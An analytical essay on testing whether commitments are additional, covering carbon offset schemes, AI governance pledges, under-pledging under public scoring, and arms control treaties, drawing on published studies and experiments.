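A carbon offset is a credit for one tonne of emissions that a project has avoided or removed. Suppose a wind farm replaces 100 tonnes of emissions from coal, and a factory buys 100 credits from it to emit 100 tonnes more than its legal limit. If nobody would have built the wind farm without the credits, total emissions stay the same. If the developer would have built it anyway, the sale raises total emissions by 100 tonnes. The wind farm looks the same in both cases, so inspecting it doesn't show whether the credits caused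 it to be built.

Under Joint Implementation, the host country gave up an allowance for every credit. The Kyoto Protocol's other project scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), had no such safeguard because it credited projects in developing countries, which had no emissions targets. The CDM is the world's largest offset programme, and *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that it will have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030.

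Developers earn credits for the difference between a project's baseline and its actual emissions, so they gain from exaggerating the baseline. If a project emits 60 tonnes and would have emitted 100 without the credits, it deserves 40 credits. If the developer persuades the certifier that the baseline was 140, it gets 80. Buyers gain too, because a larger supply lowers the price and regulators accept even credits that represent no real reduction. Certification bodies also have a financial incentive to produce more credits, as Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*.

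Some developers raised their baselines by polluting more. Calel and colleagues recount that refrigerant factories in China and Russia ran overtime to produce more HFC-23, a waste gas that strongly warms the climate, because the credits for destroying it were worth far more than the refrigerant.

### The standard tests

The CDM's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out the usual tests. India's Bureau of Energy Efficiency uses much the same ones.

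Under the legal test, actions that the law already requires should earn no credits. Landfill operators, for example, should earn none for burning off their methane if they are legally obliged to do so. The evidence is public and fairly easy to check, but the test excludes only compulsory actions, so a profitable wind farm passes even if it would have been built without credits. Credits may also give a host government a reason to delay a law that would disqualify its projects.

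Investment analysis compares a project's expected rate of return with a benchmark. The project passes if its return is below the benchmark without income from credits and above it with that income. Suppose the benchmark is 12 per cent and a wind farm developer privately expects 12.5 per cent without credits. The developer can assume slightly weaker winds or higher building costs, report 11 per cent without credits and 13 per cent with them, and pass. Calel and colleagues note that applications often left out the data behind these calculations, and that officials could not verify the results even when applications included them.

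Barrier analysis identifies obstacles to a project, such as a shortage of finance or skilled workers. Almost every large project faces some obstacle, and it is hard to show that a project overcame it because of the credits. An earlier version of the CDM Executive Board's tool let applicants choose between investment and barrier analysis, so a developer could avoid presenting a profitable project's returns.

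The common practice test checks whether others in the region are building similar projects without credits. An applicant can pass by defining "similar" so narrowly that few other projects qualify. The CDM also gave special treatment to projects that were the first of their kind, although a project may be first only because its technology has just become cheap enough to use.

A standardised baseline replaces the developer's own forecast with a published figure. California, for instance, compares the carbon stored in a forest with a regional average. Suppose the average is 100 tonnes per acre and one owner's forest holds 130 because of the species that grow there. The owner can earn credits for the extra 30 tonnes without changing anything. Owners also choose which forests to enrol, so they can pick those that are already above the average. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest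 carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the averages using forests with a more similar mix of species and estimated that about 29 per cent of the credits it analysed, or 30 million tonnes, were excess.

A certifier using a dynamic baseline measures what happens in a comparison area while the project runs, much as analysts compare treaty members with non-members. The method depends on finding a suitable area. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* that someone could deliberately damage that area to make the project look better.

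### Indian wind farms

Calel and colleagues found a way to identify some non-additional projects without estimating profits. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered for CDM credits. For each registered farm, they looked for an unregistered one built in the same state and year that was smaller, on a less windy site and further from a grid connection. If a developer built the worse farm without credits, the better one was presumably worth building without them too.

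One registered farm, at Jangi in Gujarat, had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. In the same year, another developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without credits. The smaller farm's site was expected to yield about 5 per cent less power per megawatt and was three miles further from the nearest substation.

The researchers found such a comparison for 257 of the 476 registered farms, which accounted for 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. The non-additional share is at least this high, because a farm can be non-additional even if nobody built a worse one nearby. If buyers used all of these credits to emit more, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes.

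Choosing projects by lottery would have given these farms fewer credits. Calel and colleagues attribute this partly to the Indian authorities, who wanted projects that would contribute most to development and therefore often favoured large farms in good locations, which were the least likely to need help. The CDM's board had the final say but lacked the resources and political freedom to vet applications thoroughly.

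The method assumes that no other difference between farms built in the same state and year made the smaller ones more profitable. The result held when the researchers compared only farms in the same village, or only those with turbines from the same manufacturer. The CDM could still have reduced emissions overall if it had encouraged enough other building. But for that to happen, the remaining registered farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes for every credit, which would mean they were responsible for half of India's unregistered wind capacity.

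### Forest projects

West and colleagues studied 27 projects in six countries that sold credits for preventing deforestation under an approach called REDD+. The developers had forecast how much forest would be lost without their projects, often by extending past trends. The researchers instead compared each site with a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had previously lost forest at a similar rate. They could match 26 sites well enough, and found evidence of reduced deforestation at only 6. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare their expected credits with the estimated reductions. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.5 million, or about 6 per cent, corresponded to additional reductions.

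Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, argued that the comparison areas were badly chosen. One of them belonged to an advisory group at Verra, which certified the projects. A project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of its comparison areas contained a concession and three of the four were mostly savanna. The critics also found errors in the calculations, but correcting these raised the additional share only to 9.8 per cent. Their case therefore depends mainly on the choice of comparison areas and on the satellite data, which they said missed much of the deforestation.

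Swinfield and colleagues tested the complaint about satellite data in a synthesis of six evaluations covering 44 projects. Inside the project areas, the public data set they checked showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps, so it was not missing losses there. They concluded that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, a much better record than West and colleagues found. But the 44 projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Without the nine largest issuers of credits, the ratio was about 4.

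Developers' choices explain much of the excess. They picked the reference areas from which they forecast deforestation, and these were easier to reach and less forested than the projects. In one Peruvian case, the reference area was on average 14 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, while the project was 26 hours away. Developers could also choose among several approved forecasting methods. Five of the six evaluations share authors with the synthesis, so they are not fully independent of it. The sixth, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covered 52 projects. According to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*, 19 per cent achieved the reductions they had reported.

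Comparison areas could still miss a local threat that only the developers knew about. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the inflated claims. The strongest factor the researchers could measure was how easy a forest was to reach. With a hidden factor equally strong, 13 of 23 projects would still have inflated claims, and with one three times as strong, 6 would. The researchers consider hidden factors that strong implausible. Their calculation gives more reason to doubt the projects' combined claims than those of any particular project, and five of the projects had claimed less than they achieved.

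Newer REDD+ rules no longer let developers choose the reference area. Independent data providers set the baseline from average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement, but warn that a jurisdiction may be more likely to join when it expects deforestation to fall, and would then earn credits for a decline that would have happened anyway.

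### Results across project types

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16 per cent of the projects' credits represented real emission reductions.

| Project type | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Wind power (China) | 0% |
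| Improved forest management (United States) | 0% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |

The zeros mean that the studies detected no statistically significant effect, so there may have been small reductions that they missed. Other choices make the projects look better. The deforestation figure, for example, uses developers' estimates of how much carbon their forests hold, which one study found to be 23 to 30 per cent too high. The studies cover about a fifth of all credits issued and leave out some common project types, so 16 per cent is not an estimate for the whole market.

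Factories have little commercial reason to destroy either waste gas unless they are paid to, yet the two shares are very different. An action can be additional and still earn too many credits if its baseline is inflated.

*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reviewed the wider literature and found that the most widely used programmes often overstate their impact by a factor of five to ten or more, despite repeated attempts at reform.

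### The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism

The Paris Agreement has its own crediting mechanism, under Article 6.4. An article on VoxDev warns that trading under Article 6 follows rules similar to the CDM's and could repeat its problems. In 2021 governments also agreed to admit offsets from existing CDM projects, estimated at 3 billion tonnes. The actual number may be much lower, because each project needs its host country's approval. *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline* (Jain, 2026) reports that this requirement has reduced the supply.

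The first Article 6.4 carbon credits came from a cookstove project in Myanmar. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 more than 130 organisations called for their suspension and an independent investigation, citing concerns about environmental integrity, human rights and verification. The poor record of earlier cookstove projects is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that this one exaggerated its savings.

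Host countries now have their own climate pledges (NDCs). A host that sells credits towards another country's NDC must add the tonnes back to its own emissions account, which should make it wary of approving credits that don't represent real reductions. But if its NDC allows far more emissions than it expects to produce, it can add the tonnes back and still meet its pledge without further cuts. Countries with surplus allowances were in a similar position under Joint Implementation.

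### The same tests for AI commitments

In an AI pledge regime, as in an offset scheme, the party under review would supply much of the evidence. Other governments might also judge it generously if they expected the same in return. The offset tests suggest what a sceptical reviewer should ask and how a government might pass without changing its behaviour.

| Offset test | Question about an AI commitment | Useful evidence | How an empty commitment could pass |
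|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Did the law already require it? | Laws in force on the day of the pledge, and bills close to passing | The government makes the pledge just before a planned law takes effect |
| Investment analysis | Did it cost time or revenue? | Delayed releases, lost sales, staff moved to testing | A developer blames the pledge for a delay that had technical causes |
| Barriers | What had prevented it, and did the pledge remove the obstacle? | Earlier budget refusals, new funds or legal powers | The government cites an obstacle it was already removing |
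| Common practice | Did comparable developers do it without a pledge? | Practices of developers in states without one | The reviewer accepts a very narrow definition of "comparable" |
| Baseline | Was it planned before the pledge? | Dated budgets, draft policies and company plans | A developer announces an exaggerated plan so that its government can pledge to prevent it |

The question about prior plans is probably the most useful, because a document written before anyone discussed a pledge is hard to tailor to it. But such documents are often secret, and a government can release only the ones that suit it.

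The comparison that Calel and colleagues used for wind farms could also work for AI. Suppose a government pledges that its largest developer will test models for dangerous capabilities before release. If a smaller developer in a state with no such pledge already runs the same tests, despite having less money and fewer customers who ask for them, the larger developer would probably have run them without the pledge. Failing to find such a developer would not show that the pledge changed anything, because this method detects only the most obvious cases.

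How much a developer gives up is imperfect evidence of whether its action is additional. It might accept a six-month delay to avoid a lawsuit, for example, rather than to keep its pledge. An action that takes little effort can also be additional if officials would never have got round to it without the pledge.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Calel and colleagues could use hundreds of unregistered wind farms as comparisons, but only a few states have frontier AI developers. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers can reduce the uncertainty about individual projects by buying credits from several. A reviewer judging one government's pledge cannot average out errors in this way.

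Governments also have more varied motives than wind farm developers. Investment analysis assumes that a developer builds whatever is profitable enough. A government may restrict AI to protect the public, to help its own companies or to win an election, so an analyst could not tell from a single rate of return whether the government would have acted without a pledge.

Auditors of offsets can count tonnes of emissions or hectares of forest. Swinfield and colleagues compared hectares of avoided deforestation, so they could calculate that claims were 10.7 times too high. AI commitments have no common unit for adding a month of safety testing to better protection of model weights. A reviewer can judge each commitment separately, but a figure such as "60 per cent of the pledge was additional" would depend on arbitrary choices about how much each commitment counts.

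An empty offset does harm when a buyer uses it to justify extra emissions. An empty AI pledge does not automatically permit anyone to take more risk, but it may do so indirectly if other governments relax their own rules in return or the public wrongly believes the problem is under control.

A pledge can also change later policy, which a single wind farm rarely does. Suppose a government promises to keep running a testing institute that it had already funded for three years. The pledge adds nothing at first. Four years later, a new finance minister wants to close the institute, and colleagues save it by pointing to the promise. A reviewer who tested the pledge only when the government made it would have missed this effect.

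## Checking whether public scoring leads governments to pledge less

When reviewers publish each government's record, they give it a reason to keep its pledges but also a reason to promise less, because missing a target is embarrassing and an easy target may pass without comment. A government under-pledges when it promises less than it expects or is willing to do, so that it is sure to keep the promise. If scoring leads governments to under-pledge, the compliance rate will rise without any government behaving better.

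### Why a cautious government promises less

Suppose a government thinks its policies will cut emissions by somewhere between 10 and 30 units, with every figure in that range equally likely. It earns one point of praise for each unit it pledges and loses k points for each unit by which it falls short. If it pledges p units, its expected shortfall is (p − 10)²/40, so it chooses p to maximise

p − k(p − 10)²/40.

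The best pledge is 10 + 20/k when k is at least 1. Above that pledge, each additional unit adds more in expected penalties than in praise.

| Points lost per unit missed (k) | Pledge | Chance of keeping it | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 75% | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 90% | 20 |
| 20 | 11 | 95% | 20 |

Compliance nearly doubles between the top and bottom rows, even though the example assumes the government does the same thing in each. In practice, a heavy penalty might make officials work harder to reach a given target, and a low target might let them relax.

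The pledge also depends on how uncertain the government is. With k at 4, a government that expected a cut of 15 to 25 units would pledge 17.5 instead of 15, though the average cut it expects is the same. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, derive a more general version of this result. In their model, a state pledges less as its uncertainty grows if it minds falling short more than overshooting, but pledges more if it cares more about looking ambitious.

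They tested the idea on 148 climate pledges (NDCs) under the Paris Agreement. They scored 20 features of each NDC, such as which gases it covered, to measure how vague it was, and treated vagueness as a partial sign that the government did not know what it could achieve. Vaguer NDCs tended to be less ambitious, but the relationship was weak and was statistically significant for only one of three measures of vagueness. It was stronger among democracies, where voters, courts and journalists can make breaking a promise damaging for a government. This evidence is indirect, because governments may also be vague on purpose. They measured ambition by the global warming that would follow if every country matched a given NDC, which is different from the depth of the pledge.

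Tørstad and Wiborg also asked 766 people in five democracies to choose between imaginary climate agreements. Raising the chance that an agreement would reach its target from 20 to 50 per cent made people 25 percentage points more likely to choose it. Doubling the promised cut from 20 to 40 per cent added only 6 points. If an agreement that misses its target achieves nothing, the first change raises the expected cut from 4 to 10 per cent and the second raises it from 4 to 8. So respondents seem to have valued reliability for more than its effect on the expected cut, which gives an elected government some reason to pledge cautiously.

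Public pressure can also push pledges up. In the example, if praise doubles to two points per unit while k stays at 4, the best pledge rises from 15 to 20 and the chance of keeping it falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Stankovic, Hovi and Skodvin (2023) argue in *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* that mounting social pressure for ambition may lead governments to make pledges that they prove unwilling or unable to keep. Widespread non-compliance could then weaken confidence in the agreement. They add that the pressure could undermine governments' freedom to fit their NDCs to domestic conditions, and they call for research into when such pressure works. Whether scoring lowers pledges therefore depends on whether critics punish missed targets more than weak ones.

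### The ratchet effect

A government may also hold back because success now would bring a harder target later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Since each NDC must go beyond the last one, a government that could cut 30 units straight away might pledge 10, then 20, then 30. A government that greatly exceeds its target can also expect others to press for a harder one.

*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested a strict ratchet on 368 participants in groups of four. In each of five rounds, everyone received 100 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid half a token to every member, so the group gained from it but the contributor lost. Under the ratchet, nobody could contribute less than in the previous round.

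People who faced the ratchet contributed 20.9 tokens in the first round, compared with 46.4 for people who did not. By the last round they were contributing more than the others, 35.6 tokens compared with 11.1. Over all five rounds, they averaged 28.7 tokens and the others averaged 31.5, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Gallier and colleagues attribute the caution to fear of exploitation, since participants under the ratchet could not contribute less when others contributed little. Governments under the Paris Agreement can still reduce their efforts, because only their pledges have to keep rising. The experiment also reduced the fear by letting participants contribute in five small steps per round, which raised their average contribution to 58.4 tokens with the ratchet and 59.5 without it.

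### Low pledges as a bargaining outcome

Governments may pledge little even when they don't fear missing their targets. *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) models governments that each propose only their own contribution and then vote on the whole set. All must approve, and a rejection causes a harmful delay before they try again. If each government knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate, it could cut its pledge to the lowest level they would accept, and pledges would end up at business as usual. A government that is unsure offers somewhat more, because a lower pledge raises the risk of a rejection.

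Each government in the model chooses its pledge as if it gave the other governments' payoffs a weight w. When governments bargain over everyone's contributions together, as in the standard theory, w is 1. Under pledge-and-review it is at most ½, and it is close to zero when there is little uncertainty. In Harstad (2021), *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, a worked example has n governments. Each unit that one contributes is worth α to every other, and contributing x units costs the contributor βx²/2. The pledge is then

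x = w(n − 1)α/β.

With five governments and α = β = 1, the standard theory gives a pledge of 4 units, while pledge-and-review gives at most 2. The advantage of smaller pledges in the model is that more governments take part.

Harstad's model produces low pledges without any penalty for missing them, so a low pledge alone does not show that a government feared a bad score. In the model, a government pledges more when it is less sure of the others' patience, whereas the government in the earlier example pledged less when it was less sure of its own results. The model fits the negotiations before 2015 better than later rounds, because no other government has to approve a new NDC.

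### Laboratory tests of review

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) found that review raised pledges. They divided 195 students in Germany into groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100.

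Each group chose a target, its members pledged, and they then contributed in two stages. In some groups the students also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings. Average pledges were higher with grading at any of these three points, though the statistical evidence was weak for some of them. Contributions changed less. The largest increase, 19 per cent, came with grading at the end and was of borderline statistical significance. That increase reduced the average risk of losing the €20 from 84 to 62 per cent.

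Students who graded at the end punished broken promises. Among players who had contributed equally, each extra chip pledged worsened the average grade by 0.16 on a six-point scale. But apart from practice rounds, the students played only once, so they couldn't respond to a bad grade by pledging less the next time, as governments can when they renew their NDCs every five years.

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports an experiment in which 371 participants in Singapore, in groups of three, made repeated pledges. Each person chose how much to produce, up to 40 units. Producing more earned them more but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out the round's earnings. Self-interested players were predicted to produce 25.8 units each, while 19.2 each would have been best for the group. The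 first three rounds measured each person's business-as-usual production.

In the next 15 rounds, participants in some conditions set limits on their own production every three rounds, voted on the limits and decided whether to join the agreement. Some groups also fined members for each unit above their pledge. In others, members gave reputation points to a favourite and took the same number from the third member. The researchers had a tree planted in the winner's name.

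| Condition | Pledges below business as usual | Decisions that kept the pledge | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges or evaluation | – | – | 23.5 |
| Pledges | 33% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and fines | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and peer evaluation | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

Peer evaluation halved the share of ambitious pledges, improved compliance slightly and left production unchanged, much as the theory of under-pledging predicts. But the evidence for the fall in ambition is fragile. The fall was barely significant on a simple test and not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average pledge hardly changed.

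Participants may have pledged cautiously because of how they awarded points. They rewarded low production but gave no extra points for ambitious pledges, and in groups without fines they gave more points to members with unambitious pledges. Under-pledging did little damage in this experiment, because production was no higher than in the condition where a third of the pledges were ambitious.

Lower pledges can go with better conduct. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, studied 500 participants in groups of four. In one design, each person set an individual commitment to a common project. When commitments were binding, people committed an average of 40 per cent of the amount that would have been best for the group, and invested 45 per cent. When they could break their commitments freely, they promised 65 per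 cent and invested 34 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the pledges would have wrongly concluded that binding rules reduced cooperation. Public scoring is much weaker than a binding rule, so its effect on conduct may be much smaller.

Schmidt and Ockenfels also tested a common commitment, in which everyone who joined the negotiation proposed a minimum investment and the lowest proposal applied to all of them. Average investment rose to 83 per cent of the best amount when commitments were binding and 52 per cent when they were not. A low proposal is less attractive under this rule because it also lowers what everyone else has to invest. Negotiating a separate figure for each person worked no better than individual commitments, mainly because more than half of those negotiations failed.

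A veto over other people's pledges can have a similar effect. In Lippert and Tremewan (2021), *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, participants worked in pairs. Each had 12 units and could contribute to a shared fund that paid both of them 0.75 units for every unit contributed. In the review conditions, they first made pledges, which took effect only if both approved. Otherwise, each received a fallback payment. Average earnings were about 10 per cent higher with review than without it.

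When the fallback was a fixed 12 units, contributions averaged 5.5 units, compared with 2.6 without review. When participants did not learn the fallback payments until after they had pledged, contributions averaged 3.3, although Lippert and Tremewan's version of Harstad's theory had predicted that uncertainty would raise them. They suggest that review helped because cooperative people could test a partner without risk. Approved pledges took effect automatically, so nobody could miss one. Governments have neither that guarantee nor the veto under the Paris Agreement.

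### Cautious and credible governments

China's 2035 targets look like under-pledging, since Dafnomilis and colleagues expect existing policies to achieve them. According to Down To Earth's *China's new NDC sidesteps climate stardom*, China can reach its wind and solar target by adding less than 200 gigawatts a year, compared with the 360 it added in 2024. It promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak, below recommendations of about 30 per cent.

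Down To Earth offers several guesses about China's motives. China may not have wanted to commit to too much while geopolitics was turbulent and Western governments were retreating from climate policy. It may also have been protecting its energy security, or growth in polluting industries such as steel and petrochemicals. None of these motives involves fear of a bad score. That fear could explain a target near the bottom of the range Chinese officials thought possible, but outsiders do not know that range. The finding that democracies are more cautious also does little to explain China's target, though China's leaders may still care about embarrassment abroad.

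China also left itself room to emit more by not saying at what level its emissions would peak. If emissions peaked at their 2023 level of 15.94 billion tonnes (Gt), the target would be about 14.3 to 14.8 Gt. Down To Earth calculates that a higher peak in 2028 would allow 15.1 to 15.6 Gt.

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, surveyed experts and found that the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones. If caution were the main difference between governments, those with the weakest pledges should have been the most likely to keep them. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that more than 800 diplomats and scientists took part. They judged ambition against what each country could feasibly do, given its economic strength. Among the nine parties compared, Europe came first for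 both ambition and credibility. The United States and Brazil came last for credibility and ranked above only Saudi Arabia for ambition.

The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than anything else. Capable institutions could allow a government to pledge more and also make it more likely to comply. In the earlier example, a government that expected to cut between 30 and 50 units could pledge 35 and be as likely to succeed as one that expected to cut 10 to 30 and pledged 15. But either government would still lower its chance of success by pledging more, so the survey does not show that a government can raise its pledge without added risk of missing it. The experts expected China to comply partly because its pledge was less ambitious and partly because its administration can carry out complex policies.

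The survey measures expectations, and experts who admire a government may rate it highly on everything. The survey is also old. Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* reports that the researchers completed it in 2020, when the US pledge dated from 2016. Tørstad and Wiborg cite the same research as evidence that a trade-off does appear when ambition is measured by implied warming.

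### Signs of under-pledging

None of these researchers compared the same governments with and without public scores. An analyst who suspects under-pledging therefore has to look for signs in a government's own record, and each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A government repeatedly beats its targets by a wide margin | Cheaper technology or a recession helped it | What it forecast when it set each target |
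| A target is weaker than the government's own forecast | Officials left a reasonable margin for bad luck | Whether the target is weaker than even their pessimistic forecast |
| A new pledge is weaker after a bad review | The old target was unrealistic, or costs rose | Whether the government's forecasts also worsened |
| A pledge omits a key figure, such as the peak level | The government lacks data or staff | Whether it publishes the figure elsewhere |
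| A government submits its pledge late | Ministries need time to agree on how to carry it out | Whether the final pledge goes beyond policies in force at the deadline |

A run of successes is limited evidence of how cautiously a government sets its targets. A government that set every target at the middle of its forecast range would beat about half of them. If the outcomes were independent, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of beating five in a row, compared with 24 per cent for a government that left enough margin for a 75 per cent chance of success on each target. The government's forecasts are better evidence, provided officials did not adjust them to match the targets.

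Delay is a particularly weak sign that scoring has led a government to pledge less. *Delays in nationally determined contributions often reflect credibility efforts* (2026) draws on compliance reports and case studies of countries that submitted their NDCs late after the 2023 stocktake. It concludes that many wanted to make their pledges more credible and align them with domestic policy. However, a government can align the two by lowering the pledge as well as by strengthening the policy.

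Reviewers could reduce the incentive to under-pledge by scoring ambition as well as compliance. In *COP30*, Morgan and Taylor describe a framework from a team led from Imperial College London for checking whether an NDC reflects the "highest possible ambition" that the Paris Agreement requires. If the framework makes weak pledges embarrassing, governments will probably promise more but also miss more of their targets.

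## Asking whether states wanted what they gave up: arms control

A government that wants an easy record of compliance can also promise not to do something it never intended to do. Critics say several arms control treaties amount to such promises. Governments negotiate these treaties instead of writing their own pledges, but an analyst can still ask how much each member wanted what it gave up.

The test compares what a treaty forbids with the weapons each member had, planned or valued when it signed. For a complete ban, the target T is zero, so the depth of the commitment is B, the number of weapons the state would otherwise have had. Evidence of B can come from arsenals, military budgets, test programmes and deployment plans.

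All of this evidence can mislead. Counting weapons overstates what a state gave up if it was about to retire them, and understates it if the state had no arsenal but an active research programme. A government may also plan a weapon partly to trade it away, in which case the plan does not show what it would have done without a treaty. In 1979 NATO decided to put new medium-range missiles in Western Europe and at the same time offered to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union.

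### Bans that people often call costless

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans states from placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the area was "hitherto free of them", although advances in ocean technology had raised fears that states would build military installations there. The treaty does not restrict submarines, which already carried nuclear missiles and could move and hide. Missiles fixed to the sea floor would have added little to what either superpower already had, so when states signed the ban, it required almost no change from what they would have done anyway.

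The 1977 convention on environmental modification is a slightly harder case, because one member, the United States, had seeded clouds over South-East Asia between 1967 and 1972 to increase rainfall and turn enemy supply routes to mud. But the United States renounced hostile climate modification in 1972, five years before it signed. The convention also covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so it may not forbid small-scale cloud seeding.

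The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covered weapons that armies were more interested in. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The US Army had been developing a portable laser for use against enemy optical equipment that could also damage eyes, and the Pentagon cancelled the project in the same month that governments adopted the protocol. Earlier that year, a Chinese company had offered a blinding laser for sale. Some states therefore gave up a real option. It was a limited one, because the protocol still permits lasers that blind someone incidentally while disabling equipment.

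### Limits close to existing plans, and deeper cuts

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over weapons that both had in large numbers and wanted to keep. Downs and colleagues found that the resulting limits were close to what each side had already planned. They considered the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) much deeper.

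| Agreement | Signed | Effect of its terms on the weapons covered |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Froze launchers for land-based long-range missiles but let both sides add submarine-launched missiles |
| SALT II | 1979 | Cut the number of launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70% |
| INF | 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
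| START | 1991 | Cut missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by 40% |

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the United States was not building any launchers of the kind the treaty froze, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. In SALT II, the choice of unit mattered because a missile that carries several warheads for different targets needs only one launcher. The treaty let the number of such land-based missiles grow by 40 per cent by 1985, so a reviewer who counted launchers would have recorded a cut while the number of warheads rose. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Downs and colleagues quote, saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and both sides' projected programmes.

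A limit set at the planned level may still have had some effect. Each side feared that the other would build more than it had announced, and either might have expanded its own plans in response. If SALT reduced that fear, a baseline based on the plans of 1972 or 1979 understates what the two sides would have built without the limits. But plans alone cannot show whether SALT had this effect.

INF required both sides to destroy missiles they had only recently deployed, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Neither INF nor START specified penalties for cheating, so both seem to contradict the argument that deep cooperation needs strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist but question how deep they were, because the Soviet political system behind the old arms build-up soon disappeared. They compare using that build-up as a baseline to measuring NATO's achievement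 against Germany's behavior during the Second World War. The objection is stronger for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for INF, signed four years earlier.

START expired in 2009, and INF ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, which later limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The Seabed Treaty remains in force. An analyst who counts compliance only under current treaties may therefore include too many that required states to give up little they wanted, because some of the more demanding treaties have ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an important exception. It is still in force, and the United States and Russia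 each destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons under it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Downs and colleagues report that scholars regard the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. It limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The three largest naval powers scrapped many ships and abandoned others they were building.

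All the parties broke the rules in some way. The treaty allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Japan also fortified Pacific islands it had promised to leave unfortified.

Some of this fits the managerial view that unclear rules cause breaches. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", and the US Navy justified its heavy carriers with a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues reply that unclear rules cannot explain ships that were secretly larger than announced. The historian Robert Kaufman found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged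 it from responding to those it knew about.

The violations are poor evidence that the treaty had no effect. The American carriers were about 9 per cent over the limit, a small excess compared with the battleships that the parties scrapped or never finished. The parties might have given up some of those ships anyway to save money, but a treaty with many breaches can still restrain states far more than one with perfect compliance, such as the Seabed Treaty.

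### Biological weapons: one ban with different costs

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced such weapons for the United States in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of its stocks. His advisers saw little military use for them because the country had nuclear weapons. The convention therefore required the United States to give up almost nothing that it had not already renounced by 1972.

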